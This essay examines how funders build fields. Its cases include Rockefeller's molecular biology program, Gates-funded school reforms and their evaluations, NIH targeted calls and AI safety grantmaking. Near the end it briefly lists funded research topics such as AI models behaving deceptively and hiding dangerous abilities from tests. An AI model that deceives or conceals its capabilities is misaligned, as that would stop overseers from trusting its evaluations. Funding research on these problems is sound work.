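| Critique of the movement | Horowitz, for the Scaife Foundation | Accepted it and moved their money |
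| Federalist Society | Law students | Supported it as it grew |
| Newer law firms | Lawyers who had learned from the failures | Supported them in place of the older type |

Entrepreneurs supplied most of the ideas, and funders helped most by noticing what was working, copying it, and ending support for what wasn't. Teles concluded that successful donors spread their bets, learn from the results, and don't expect much from grand plans. He thought conservative donors did well partly because they knew the founders personally and trusted their own judgment of them more than numerical measures. He also found that change came from new organizations, and that old ones adapted late or never.

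Teles warned against copying the movement's organizations, which responded to its particular problems. The movement also had an advantage that most young fields lack, because businesses and rich people can expect to gain from limited government. Muehlhauser thinks this may be the biggest reason the closely related neoliberal movement in economics succeeded. A research field whose benefits go to everyone, or to people not yet born, can't count on donors with that incentive.

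### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

The closest precedent for a funder designing a science is the Rockefeller Foundation's support of what became molecular biology. In *The Management of Science* (1976), Kohler used the foundation's archives to reconstruct how the program worked.

From 1913 to 1933, the Rockefeller charities spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences. Almost all of it went into buildings and endowments, mostly at a few major institutions, and the universities decided what to study. The trustees preferred this because they feared appearing to dictate the course of science. By the mid-1920s, though, universities had grown so much that the foundation could no longer influence all of science by giving them capital. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, a lawyer and trustee, reorganized the foundation so that its officers could concentrate on research problems they had chosen.

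Warren Weaver, a mathematician and physicist, took charge of the foundation's natural sciences program in 1932. He believed that the tools of physics and chemistry could transform biology. The idea was not new to biologists, and some geneticists already expected the next big advance to be a chemical explanation of the gene. Weaver could fund such work, and because he wasn't a biologist, he thought more about large problems than about established disciplines. His first plan also included earth science, psychology and much else. The foundation's president removed most of these additions, and the Depression forced further cuts. Kohler thinks this helped, because it left a coherent program built around one theme.

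#### How Weaver chose and shaped the work

The Depression also changed the kind of grants Weaver could make. He had hoped to give large sums to institutions, but after 1933 he had to rely on medium-sized project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years. A typical grant paid for a physical scientist and a biologist to apply a new technique to a biological problem. Harold Urey and a group of Columbia University biologists and biochemists used heavy water, Niels Bohr and two colleagues used radioactive isotopes to study physiology, and The Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them very fast. By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics. At the average rate, all 39 would have cost around $260,000 a year.

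Weaver at first relied on outside committees to find good applicants. As he grew more confident, he sought people out himself and often discreetly influenced their projects. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he and his staff looked for researchers who worked across disciplines and persuaded them to take up biology. The foundation thus chose the general problem, the type of method and most of the people. The scientists designed the experiments and stayed at their own universities, which paid for the facilities. Weaver had less control than the manager of a modern managed program, but far more than a panel that ranks the applications it receives.

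He also limited funding where he thought it would be wasted. He kept funding for experimental embryology small because the field was healthy and not yet ready for the new techniques. In nutrition, where government and drug companies already paid for a lot of research, he funded only the biochemistry of vitamins. Biophysics had promise but almost no jobs, departments or agreed problems. Building it up would have required endowing professorships, equipping laboratories and training recruits, which the foundation was unwilling to do in 1938. Biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology already had trained people and a record of success. So even this unusually active funder preferred redirecting established disciplines to creating one from almost nothing.

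#### The objections of the 1930s

In December 1933 the trustees appointed a committee to review the foundation's work, and some of the scientists it consulted the next year disliked the whole approach. Henry Dakin, a biochemist with his own laboratory, wanted "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism". Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, argued that scientists would change their subjects to get grants. He suspected that the foundation had backed some projects more because they fitted its scheme than because they were feasible. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to have so much power over biology, and thought the program was much less new than its managers believed.

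Fosdick kept the program but told Weaver to be more skeptical. The medical dean David Edsall, a trustee who supported Weaver, had found the claims for research on hormones and sex too optimistic. By the late 1930s Weaver had given up those areas, with some relief. Flexner's worry about grants was harder to answer. Fosdick admitted in his own report that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, many institutions would become enthusiastic about astronomy.

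Weaver's verdict in 1936 was more modest than most later accounts. He wrote that a considerable part of the money had produced more research without significantly changing its nature or quality. He believed the program's main success was in bringing about some research and some changes of interest that would not have happened otherwise, though this success was still more potential than actual. Because he was defending his own program, his admission of its limits is more convincing than his claim of success. Kohler finds a deeper effect in biochemistry, where a new generation, many of them from the program, had learned to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge by the end of the decade.

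#### Did Rockefeller create molecular biology?

Weaver coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938, but the discipline took shape over the following decades, and historians disagree about how much the Rockefeller Foundation contributed to it. García Deister (2011) reviews the dispute in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard view that the foundation's policies in the 1930s were central to the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. She agreed that the foundation had provided steady funding and had sped up the use of physical techniques in biology, which she called the colonization of biology by physics. But she argued that transferring techniques was not the same as building a discipline, and that the foundation's contribution to the discipline was more apparent than real.

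Four historians, Edward Yoxen, John Fuerst, Robert Olby and Ditta Bartels, published replies disputing her case. Yoxen saw the program as an attempt to select problems, methods and experimental systems and to coordinate the results, which changed what counted as an explanation in biology. Fuerst argued that physics had supplied some of the new field's problems as well as its tools. In a 1991 book, Kohler thought Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines.

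Lily Kay gave the foundation a larger role in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993). According to the publisher's description on AbeBooks, she argued that leading scientists and foundations had systematically steered biology toward a preconceived vision of science and society. Weaver's 1934 report to the trustees, quoted by Kohler, gives this some support. In it, he asked whether genetics might make it possible to breed "superior men" and whether science could "rationalize human behavior". A funder that chooses a field's agenda can also bring its social hopes to the field, and later generations may judge those hopes much more harshly than its trustees did.

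Part of the disagreement is about whether Rockefeller changed what some scientists did in the 1930s and whether those changes produced a discipline 30 years later. There is good evidence for the first claim, since the grants, instruments and collaborations are all on record. The second is much weaker, because governments took over as major funders during and after the Second World War, and many discoveries came from outside Weaver's plans or after them.

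Hindsight makes the second claim look stronger than it is. García Deister's example is the operon, a model of how bacteria switch genes on and off that François Jacob and Jacques Monod published in 1961. Historians often describe gene regulation as one of the basic problems that the foundation had set for biology, and the operon as its solution. García Deister argues that this account uses the later answer to project the problem back onto the 1930s. Any funder with a broad enough agenda can claim later successes in the same way.

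### How far to trust these histories

Almost everyone who writes about field building starts with fields people have heard of. Even the failures in Muehlhauser's survey are well known, with books about them and loyal supporters. If a foundation paid for three conferences and a professorship in a subject that then disappeared, the effort probably left nothing for him to read. He may be right that the obvious methods often work, but a funder can't learn from his survey how often. Farnham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by including many fields that are still struggling, though they would also have trouble finding a field that vanished completely.

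Outside events also make it hard to assign credit. Farnham and colleagues present the 63 percent fall in US teenage pregnancy between 1990 and 2013 as a success for an organized field, though they note that researchers are looking into whether changing social norms and the economy contributed. Bioethics depended on doctors leaving an opening, and neoliberal economists on the stagflation of the 1970s, when high inflation and unemployment discredited their rivals. A funder can prepare people for such an opening, but most of them will never get one, and historians will not write about them.

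Foundations have paid for some of the histories of field building. Five foundations fund the Bridgespan initiative behind Nothmann and colleagues' paper, and the paper presents three of them, Skoll, Nellie Mae and Pisces, as good examples. Five others, including Robert Wood Johnson, paid for a study by Hirschhorn and Gilmore (2004), *Ideas in Philanthropic Field Building*. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* lists more than a dozen case studies and literature reviews that Open Philanthropy commissioned or supported. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, written for donors, credits the foundation with rooting the new science "almost singlehandedly" and does not mention the historians' dispute.

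These accounts probably make funders look more active and more successful than they were, because a grantmaker has more reason to record a bold early grant that succeeded than the name of the applicant who suggested it. Foundation money doesn't make the accounts false, however. Kohler found Flexner's objections and Weaver's doubts in the foundation's own files, and Muehlhauser, a funder's employee, was frank about how little he knew.

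A better test would begin with old grant records instead of famous fields. A researcher could take every subject in which a few large foundations paid for a first conference or research center in the 1970s, find out who proposed each one, and check which subjects still had journals and jobs 20 years later. That would show how often funders' own ideas lasted compared with their applicants' ideas. The researcher would still have to allow for the extra money and attention that funders may have given their own ideas.

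## Education reforms designed by foundations

Histories of field building leave out most failures, but those in American school reform are documented. Since the 1990s, a few very rich donors have announced plans to improve public schools, spent hundreds of millions of dollars carrying them out, and in most cases paid outside researchers to check test scores and graduation rates. Several of the results were disappointing, and critics of active grantmaking often cite them.

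In a comment on Karnofsky's 2013 GiveWell blog post about passive funding, Sarah Caldwell called the Gates Foundation's push for small schools worse than fruitless because it took districts' time and energy away from work that might have helped. She argued that when a business idea fails, investors lose money but customers at least got a product, whereas a nonprofit's failed idea may leave the people it serves worse off. Karnofsky agreed that the danger was real, but answered that active funding had also produced GAVI and that a passive funder can do harm too if it backs an over-aggressive organization.

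### The Gates Foundation's small high schools

In 2000 the Gates Foundation began a national program to make high schools smaller, often with 400 students or fewer. The theory was that adults in a small school would know every student, which would make it easier to teach demanding courses well. More students, especially poor, Black and Hispanic ones, would then leave ready for college. In *The Gates Foundation and Small Schools*, Jim Shelton, a foundation program director, told Rethinking Schools that "size is an enabler" of good teaching and not the goal itself.

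The Gates Foundation funded outside organizations that either started new schools or split large existing ones into several small ones on the same campus. Some grants paid to copy a few small schools, such as High Tech High in San Diego, that had already done well with a wide range of students. By 2008 the foundation had spent $2 billion on 2,602 schools in 45 states and the District of Columbia, according to its own review, *All Students Ready for College, Career and Life*.

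The foundation hired two research organizations, the American Institutes for Research and SRI International, to evaluate the program starting in 2001. *Evaluation of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation’s High School Grants Initiative* (Evan, Huberman and colleagues, 2006) describes how the evaluators surveyed students and teachers, visited classrooms, compared test scores, and graded samples of students' work. They also studied the schools that students in the new schools would probably have attended otherwise. An article from the evaluation, *Contrasting Paths to Small School Reform*, reports better attendance and some signs of higher achievement in the newly founded schools, but neither in the converted schools during the study.

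The foundation kept expanding while these results came in. In 2005 the evaluators called the quality of student work in all the schools they had studied "alarmingly low". Education Week (2005) reported that the foundation was awarding new grants that fall, including some for Portland, Los Angeles and Atlanta. A year later, according to Education Week (2006), it was still planning a study of whether its overall high school strategy worked.

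Bill Gates announced the foundation's retreat from small schools in *2009 Annual Letter from Bill Gates* (Gates, 2009). He wrote that many of the schools had not raised achievement in any significant way, and that starting new schools had worked better than trying to change existing ones. Many of the small schools had better attendance and graduation rates than their peers, but most fell short on the measure he cared about, which was how many students graduated ready for college. The foundation turned to improving teachers and to copying the most successful schools, nearly all of them charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. Chalkbeat's *Report again finds graduation rate gains at city’s small schools* dates the end of the foundation's small-schools giving to 2008.

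### What New York's lotteries showed

New York City had used the money differently. Under Mayor Michael Bloomberg, the city closed dozens of large high schools with high dropout rates and used $150 million from the Gates Foundation to replace them with small ones of about 100 students per grade. Educators and reform groups, rather than the foundation, proposed the new schools in a competition held by the school system, and aspiring principals had to submit detailed plans. The competition was close to a topical request for proposals, with the size of school fixed in advance. Each approved school received $400,000 in start-up grants over four or five years and help from an organization such as New Visions for Public Schools. The schools opened one grade at a time.

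New York's admissions system also allowed an unusually good test of its small schools. Eighth-graders ranked up to 12 high schools, and when too many of them wanted the same small school, the system in effect chose among them by lottery. Of the 123 small schools that opened between 2002 and 2008 and didn't select by grades, 105 had enough applicants for a lottery. Bloom and Unterman explain in *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates* that in a large group, lottery winners and losers are alike on average before they start high school. Later differences between them are therefore due to the schools.

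MDRC, a nonprofit research firm, first reported gains from these lotteries in 2010, after the foundation had turned to other work. MDRC's *Long-Term Findings Show New York City’s Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* (2026) gives the latest results. It tracks 16,000 students who started high school between 2005 and 2008 until six years after they were due to graduate. The percentages below come from FutureEd's *Small Schools’ Long-Term Effects on Student Outcomes*, a column by the education reporter Jill Barshay.

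| Outcome | Small schools | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated from high school | 76% | 68% |
| Started college after high school | 53% | 43% |
| Earned a two-year degree within six years | about 10% | about 10% |
| Earned a four-year degree within six years | almost 15% | 12% |

MDRC found no effect on employment or earnings, though it may be too early to tell because many of the students were still in college. The small schools cost more per student but less per graduate, because more students finished on time.

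The lottery results show a much smaller gain than the foundation's early figures. Its review found an average graduation rate of 70 percent at 47 new schools, compared with 35 percent at the schools they replaced. Part of that gap may have come from differences between the students. The lottery comparison is also likely to show a smaller gain because students who lost the lottery went to more than 200 other high schools, many of them presumably better than the ones the city had closed.

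Gates funded MDRC's research, but the use of a lottery left evaluators little room to bias the results in the funder's favor. Education Next's *More Research Showing Small Schools Work, Gates Remains Silent* reports that economists at MIT and Duke also found gains in a separate lottery study. The new schools may have helped their own students partly by making conditions worse for others. While the new schools were filling up one grade at a time, enrollment rose in the remaining large schools, and Barshay writes that more students suffered from overcrowding than benefited from the small schools. If students who lost the lottery were among those in overcrowded schools, the comparison slightly overstates the small schools' benefits.

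Both sides of the argument about active funding can use this case. The foundation spent $2 billion on a national program that mostly missed its goal, and it kept expanding the program after its own evaluators had warned it. Yet one version of the program worked, and the foundation gave up on small schools just before the best evidence arrived. Even then, it was partly right to complain that a diploma doesn't make a student ready for college. In New York, small schools led about ten more students in every hundred to start college but only two or three more to earn a four-year degree.

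Joel Klein, who ran the city's schools at the time, thinks other cities did worse because they divided large schools without building a new culture in each part. He is not neutral, but the foundation's evaluators had also found that new schools did better than converted ones. It is still unknown whether New York's method would work elsewhere. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *NYC Small Schools of Choice evidence summary* (2017) rated the program just below its top tier, a rating it uses mainly for programs tested well in only one place.

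### Paying and promoting teachers by results

Gates argued in his letter that a child's teacher matters more than the choice of school, because student achievement varies only half as much between schools as between classrooms in the same school. This reasoning led to the foundation's next large program, the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching. Three school districts (Memphis, Pittsburgh and Hillsborough County in Florida) and four groups of charter schools agreed to score every teacher on classroom observations and on how much students' test results improved. They would use the scores to decide whom to hire, train, promote, pay more or dismiss. The foundation expected better teaching, especially for poor minority students, to raise graduation rates and college attendance.

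The program cost $597 million between 2009 and 2016. The foundation gave $237 million of this, and most of the other $360 million came from the districts' and charter groups' own budgets, federal grants and other local sources. The foundation asked the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the program. Over six years they recorded what each site did and compared its students with those at similar schools outside the program. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the program had not achieved its goals for achievement or graduation. Results did change in a few cases. High school English improved in Pittsburgh and the charter schools, but math in grades 3 to 8 got worse in the charter schools.

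*Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated*, a shorter account by Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), reports that the sites built the scoring systems. But by the end, most sites classed only 1 to 2 percent of teachers as ineffective, apparently in part because observers had become more generous. Effective teachers were no more likely to stay than before, though ineffective ones were more likely to leave. In the Memphis district, 91 percent of teachers agreed that outstanding teachers should earn more, but only 30 percent said the district's pay system motivated them to improve.

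Three of the four states involved also introduced teacher evaluations with consequences during the program, so many comparison schools were trying something similar. The study therefore measures what the foundation's version added to those state policies, and the general approach may have done somewhat more good than the comparison suggests.

### Newark and the Zuckerberg gift

In September 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared on Oprah Winfrey's television show with New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, and Newark's mayor, Cory Booker. They announced that Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan would give $100 million to Newark's schools. Other donors matched the gift. The combined $200 million was only about 4 percent of what the district would spend over five years, but it gave officials the flexibility to attempt a lot at once.

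The state had controlled Newark's schools since 1995. Cami Anderson, the superintendent Christie appointed, replaced more than half the principals in three years. The district adopted a new curriculum and agreed to a contract with the teachers' union that included performance pay. It also closed 11 elementary and middle schools and gave families a single application for district and charter schools. The share of students in charter schools rose from 14 to 28 percent.

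Zuckerberg's foundation paid for the main evaluation, *School District Reform in Newark* (Chin, Kane and colleagues, 2019). It used a value-added model, which measures how much students learn in a year instead of how high they score. The model predicts each student's score from earlier scores, background and the mix of students at the school. Achievement growth has improved if Newark's students, relative to the rest of New Jersey, beat their predicted scores by more than they did before the reforms.

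Growth fell at first in both subjects. By the fifth year, growth in English was significantly higher than before the reforms, and growth in math was not significantly different. Chin and colleagues then separated changes inside schools from the effect of students moving to schools where students learned more. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.07 is about the difference between having an experienced teacher and having a novice.

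| Change from 2010–11 to 2016 | English | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Inside schools | +0.026 | −0.080 |
| From students moving between schools | +0.043 | +0.043 |
| Total (rounded) | +0.070 | −0.036 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from giving more students places in schools that were already good. Newark's charter schools had been unusually effective before Zuckerberg's gift, and several of the schools the district closed were among its weakest. Attempts to improve existing schools did much worse, at least in math. The Olin Foundation had similarly succeeded by funding more law-school centers on a model Henry Manne had already tested.

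Weber and Baker (2017), in *NEPC Review*, dispute even the English gain. New Jersey changed its tests in 2015, the year Newark's scores jumped, and many nearby districts with similar students improved too. Weber and Baker also point out that the charter schools had more resources and different students, so their success may have little to do with being charter schools.

Chin and colleagues answer that English growth rose by 0.07 in New Jersey's other poor districts between 2014 and 2016, and by twice as much in Newark. But Newark's growth had been falling until 2014. If the new test explains the whole 0.07 and raised Newark's growth by the same amount, Newark had only returned to its level before the reforms. Over the whole period, Newark gained 0.044 more than the other districts. The benefit from moving students is more certain, because it began before the test changed and grew steadily.

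### The Annenberg Challenge and inBloom

The publisher Walter Annenberg gave $500 million to American public schools in 1993, and other donors and governments more than matched it. Annenberg left the planning to local groups, which designed a separate project for each place. In Chicago, the Consortium on Chicago School Research found that test scores had improved no faster in participating schools than in others in the city. Leaving the design to local groups evidently doesn't guarantee success either.

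The nonprofit inBloom used about $100 million, mostly from the Gates Foundation, to build a shared system for storing student records, so that teachers could use software from many companies with the same data. It launched in 2013, but parents objected to a private organization holding sensitive information about their children, and states withdrew. In April 2014 inBloom announced that it was closing, before anyone had found out whether the system helped students learn.

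### Five ways a designed program fails

These programs failed in different ways, and a funder needs to know which one it is facing, because each calls for a different response.

| Way of failing | Best evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is wrong | Intensive Partnerships: sites scored their teachers, but students gained little | No site fully carried out the plans for pay, training and staffing |
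| The theory is right, but people carry it out badly | Small schools: new ones did better than converted ones | Conversion may have been a bad idea from the start |
| People whom the funder didn't consult resist | inBloom: parents' objections closed it | Its educational value was never tested |
| The funder expands before testing | Small schools: new grants continued despite poor early results | A few existing small schools had done well |
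| The funder stops before the results are in | Small schools: the lottery results came after the retreat | Results elsewhere were weak, and New York's were mixed |

The first two explanations, incomplete implementation and a flawed theory, are the hardest to tell apart. Stecher and colleagues listed both as possible and couldn't say which was to blame. Poor minority students had about the same access to effective teachers as other students when the program began, which counts against the theory because there was little inequality for the program to correct. Some teachers are also much better than others, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to turn a weak teacher into a strong one.

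People can also defend a bad plan indefinitely by blaming poor execution. The Intensive Partnerships relied on principals to give some of their staff poor ratings, knowing that those people might lose their jobs. If principals in almost every site avoid doing so, the fault is arguably in the plan. Stecher and colleagues recommended measuring how fully people carry out each part of a reform, which would at least show which parts had been tested fairly.

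Opposition explains inBloom's failure much better than it explains Newark's results. Newark's reforms were unpopular enough that Ras Baraka, a school principal who campaigned against them, became mayor in 2014, and Anderson resigned the next year. But most of the plan went ahead. The early fall in learning may have come from the disruption of new staff, new materials and school closures, so it is hard to tell whether consulting people first would have prevented it.

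Testing first would probably have helped the small schools program most. The successful schools that the foundation knew of had started small, which was weak evidence about what would happen if a district divided a school of 2,000 students into five. A trial of both kinds of school in each of ten cities might have shown the difference for a fraction of $2 billion. Even a success might not have spread, because a school system is a complex problem, as Kania, Kramer and Russell used the term in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

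Testing takes time, and a funder can also give up too early. After three years, learning in Newark had fallen in both subjects, and an evaluator might have recommended abandoning the reforms before English recovered. A funder that cancels part of a program early, as ARIA later did with Safeguarded AI, risks the same mistake. The Gates Foundation could have reduced this risk by looking at its results city by city. It already had promising graduation rates from New York when it gave up, and could have stopped paying for conversions while testing New York's method elsewhere.

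### What carries over to a research field

If a foundation's plan for a research field is foolish, scientists can refuse the money and work on something else, whereas students at the schools Newark closed had to move to other schools. Caldwell's worry about harm to the people a program serves therefore applies less strongly to research, although a badly designed organization can still waste several years of a good researcher's career. Scientists are also less able to refuse when one funder supplies most of a field's money.

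Scientists who take a funder's money can resist quietly by describing their old projects in the funder's new vocabulary, much as principals filled in the new forms and rated nearly every teacher effective. This may be one reason why much of Warren Weaver's spending in the 1930s didn't change the nature of the research.

The bigger difference is in measurement. Gates wrote that a foundation has no customers to "beat you up when you get things wrong" and no stock price to measure how it is doing. But the schools his foundation funded at least had standardized tests, graduation records and thousands of similar schools for comparison. A young research field may have nothing like this. A foundation that creates an organization to inspect software can count inspections, but there may be no agreed way to tell whether they prevented any failures.

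Without test scores, the Intensive Partnerships might have looked like a success. Every site built a scoring system, most teachers thought the evaluations had helped them teach better, and the sites kept many of the policies after the grants ended. Funders often judge work in a new field by this sort of evidence, which makes up most of the surveys of MacKenzie Scott's recipients and Ford's BUILD grantees. But participants can sincerely believe that a program is working when it isn't.

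A young field could sometimes use New York's method. Suppose a training program for new researchers has 100 places and 150 acceptable applicants. It could admit the best 50, draw lots among the other 100 for the remaining places, and compare how many lottery winners and losers are doing good research five years later. With only 50 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points, about as large as the small schools' effect on college enrollment, so the program would have to repeat the lottery for several years or pool its results with similar programs. Even then, it would learn only whether the training helped the applicants in the lottery. A funder that creates a single new institute can't run a lottery.

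## Calls for proposals on topics the funder chooses

When research funders issue a request for proposals (RFP) on topics they have chosen, they have to know what kind of work is missing, but not who could do it or how. New York's school system made a similar compromise when it fixed the size of its new high schools and let educators propose most of the rest.

### Who controls each step

A funder first chooses the topics, and it makes the final decision even when it asks for advice. For its Provocative Questions program, the National Cancer Institute (2012) collected ideas from cancer researchers through workshops and online submissions. A contractor counted the existing papers and earlier grants on these ideas, which helped the institute choose 24 questions.

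The institute is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which issues many targeted calls. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined how scientists respond to them. NIH staff told Myers that some topics come from members of Congress, who ask for work on particular diseases. Staff choose others to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where NIH has no active grants.

The wording of the call determines how much freedom applicants have. For its 2025 call on technical AI safety, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, with suggested projects for each. It marked eight as favorites and three as areas where it would set a high bar, and it encouraged applicants who could choose between areas to avoid those three. It expected to fund some work outside the list, but admitted that the list leaned toward areas its evaluators knew. One of the three was entirely new approaches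 to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Most such ideas probably fail, so a high bar is understandable, but it disadvantages researchers whose ideas the funder hasn't thought of.

Applicants decide whether to respond and what to propose. Open Philanthropy first asked them for a 300-word expression of interest, which it hoped to answer within two weeks. This saves a lot of work for people who would be rejected anyway, but the funder has to turn down some projects after reading only a paragraph or two.

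The funder regains control during review. Open Philanthropy's staff investigated the proposals themselves and aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. NIH convenes a separate panel of scientists for each call and reserves money for the winners, so proposals on neglected topics don't have to compete with those on popular topics. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said one reason for such calls was that risky science may do badly in ordinary peer review.

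A funder can also ask applicants to revise a proposal before it decides. Open Philanthropy told some applicants to revise and resubmit, and kept its form open for three months after the deadline so that they could. NIH's decision on an application to a targeted call is final, but a rejected scientist can revise the proposal and enter it in NIH's open competition, which isn't limited to the call's topic.

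### The price of changing a scientist's direction

A call can build a field only if it changes what somebody works on. To estimate how hard that is, Myers compared scientists who applied to NIH's targeted calls with scientists who could have applied but didn't. The first step was to measure how closely each scientist's past papers matched the text of a call. The formula adds up the topics that two documents share:

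similarity of *a* and *b* = sum over all topics *j* of (*w* of *j* in *a*) × (*w* of *j* in *b*)

*w* of *j* in a document = λ × √(1/*f*)

Here *f* is how common the topic is across all documents, and λ increases with how often the topic appears in the document itself. Multiplying the two square roots gives 1/*f*, so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer counts 100 times as much. For example, two papers that both discuss dengue are probably more closely related than two that both discuss cells.

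Myers then modeled how scientists decide whether to apply. In the model, they weigh the money on offer and the likely number of competitors against the effort of applying, which grows with the distance between the call and their earlier work. Because calls differ in both money and distance, Myers could estimate how much extra money makes up for a given distance.

NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to make scientists willing to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether scientists applied as being at the 80th percentile.

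One standard deviation is a small change in topic. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a very similar next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same kind of monkey. A project about one standard deviation further away would be to test a vaccine against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV. Most people outside virology would hardly notice the difference between these two projects.

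Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. In an invented example, a 10 percent chance of a $500,000 grant is worth $50,000. To attract the same scientist to the more distant topic, the funder could offer a 10 percent chance of $2 million or a 40 percent chance of $500,000. If the chance of winning stayed at 10 percent, a funder with $40 million could make 80 grants of $500,000 to scientists already close to its topic, or 20 grants of $2 million to scientists slightly further away.

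Drawing established scientists from a distant field into a new one is likely to cost far more than this, and money may not be enough. A call will mostly attract people who already work near the topic. Those who come from further away may also do less influential work at first, because papers tend to have less impact the further their authors have moved from their earlier research.

Part of the cost of changing topics may be lower in AI safety. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a machine-learning researcher who starts studying deceptive behavior in AI models can keep using much of the same software. Myers's estimate is also of little use for predicting how doctoral students would respond, since they have few past papers to move away from. A call that pays for students and new faculty may redirect more research per dollar than one that pays well-known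 professors to change subject. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered start-up money for new academic labs.

However, Myers found in the published paper that the extra cost of targeted calls may be more than offset because the scientists who apply for them tend to be more productive. A funder may therefore get very good research from a call even if it leads hardly any scientists to change topics.

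### What researchers do after the grant

In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched people whose grants had aims set by the funding agency with similar people who had proposed their own aims. They sorted each person's papers into topics and compared the mix before, during and after the grant. Grants with agency-set aims changed researchers' interests more, but both groups tended to drift back toward their old subjects after the grants ended.

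The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence that targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland changed researchers' topics more than open grants did. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' work as a whole shifted only gradually. They may have done the promised project alongside their usual research. The study looked only at publications, so it would miss the results of a program meant to produce patents or contracts with companies.

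*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) compared winners of targeted grants in Sweden with rejected applicants and with similar scientists who hadn't applied. Applicants moved toward the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but rejected applicants moved about as much as winners.

This could mean that writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators that they keep even without the grant. If so, a call redirects many more researchers than it funds. But it could also mean that the applicants were already heading toward the topic, in which case the call didn't affect what they studied. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have settled which explanation is right. A funder should want to know, because calls would seem a cost-effective way to redirect research under the first explanation and nearly useless for that purpose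 under the second.

Open grants may also produce more influential work. Grants from the open programs of France's national research funding agency, created in 2005, raised researchers' citations more than twice as much as grants from its thematic programs. However, the open programs were more competitive, so their winners may have had better projects. Freedom can also change what scientists study, as it did for the Howard Hughes investigators, but the investigators, not the funder, chose the new directions.

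### Two calls in AI safety

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on its 2025 technical call, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants could ask for computing costs, a single project of six months to two years, support for an existing research group, or money to start a new one, which had to meet a higher standard. Besides the areas already mentioned, the call covered tests of whether AI models hide dangerous abilities, ways to erase hazardous knowledge from a model, and methods of estimating how often a model will do something rare but disastrous.

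The call helped the technical team more than triple its giving that year. The increase is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how the money was divided among the 21 areas or how many recipients were new to the subject.

Britain's government took a broader approach. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project in the summer of 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the advisory board included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser and Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute had by then awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.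 The average was about £450,000 per project.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists many other partners, including Canadian and Australian government bodies, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, the British research agency. Recipients could get up to £1 million, plus computing resources and possible investment from private funders. The project invited researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science, but the institute's own alignment team offered to help shape their work. Researchers from outside the field probably need this help most, and they are the least able to tell when the advice is wrong.

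In February the government still planned a second round. The institute later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. If alignment researchers behave like the British scientists whom Madsen and Nielsen studied, a cognitive scientist who takes up alignment for a two-year project has little reason to stay without another grant to apply for.

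### Funds that leave the topic open

Three AI safety funders set a broad purpose and let applicants choose both the topic and the project. They differ mainly in who decides:

| Funder | Who decides | Approximate giving in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | A few fund managers, who assess applications as they arrive | $3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Temporary evaluators, who recommend grants to donors | $35 million in 89 grants |
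| Manifund | Individual regrantors, each of whom can approve grants independently, and other donors | $6 million in 234 grants |

The Long-Term Future Fund concentrates on grants of $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Manifund's grants averaged about $26,000, and it can pay them within days. Its regrantors can fund an odd idea without persuading a committee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants averaged about $390,000. Scott Alexander had cited its quick judgments as an example for Coefficient Giving to follow.

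Even these funders favor some topics. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, has published his priorities, which include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. Applicants who read them may adjust their proposals to fit, much as they would for a call on a set topic.

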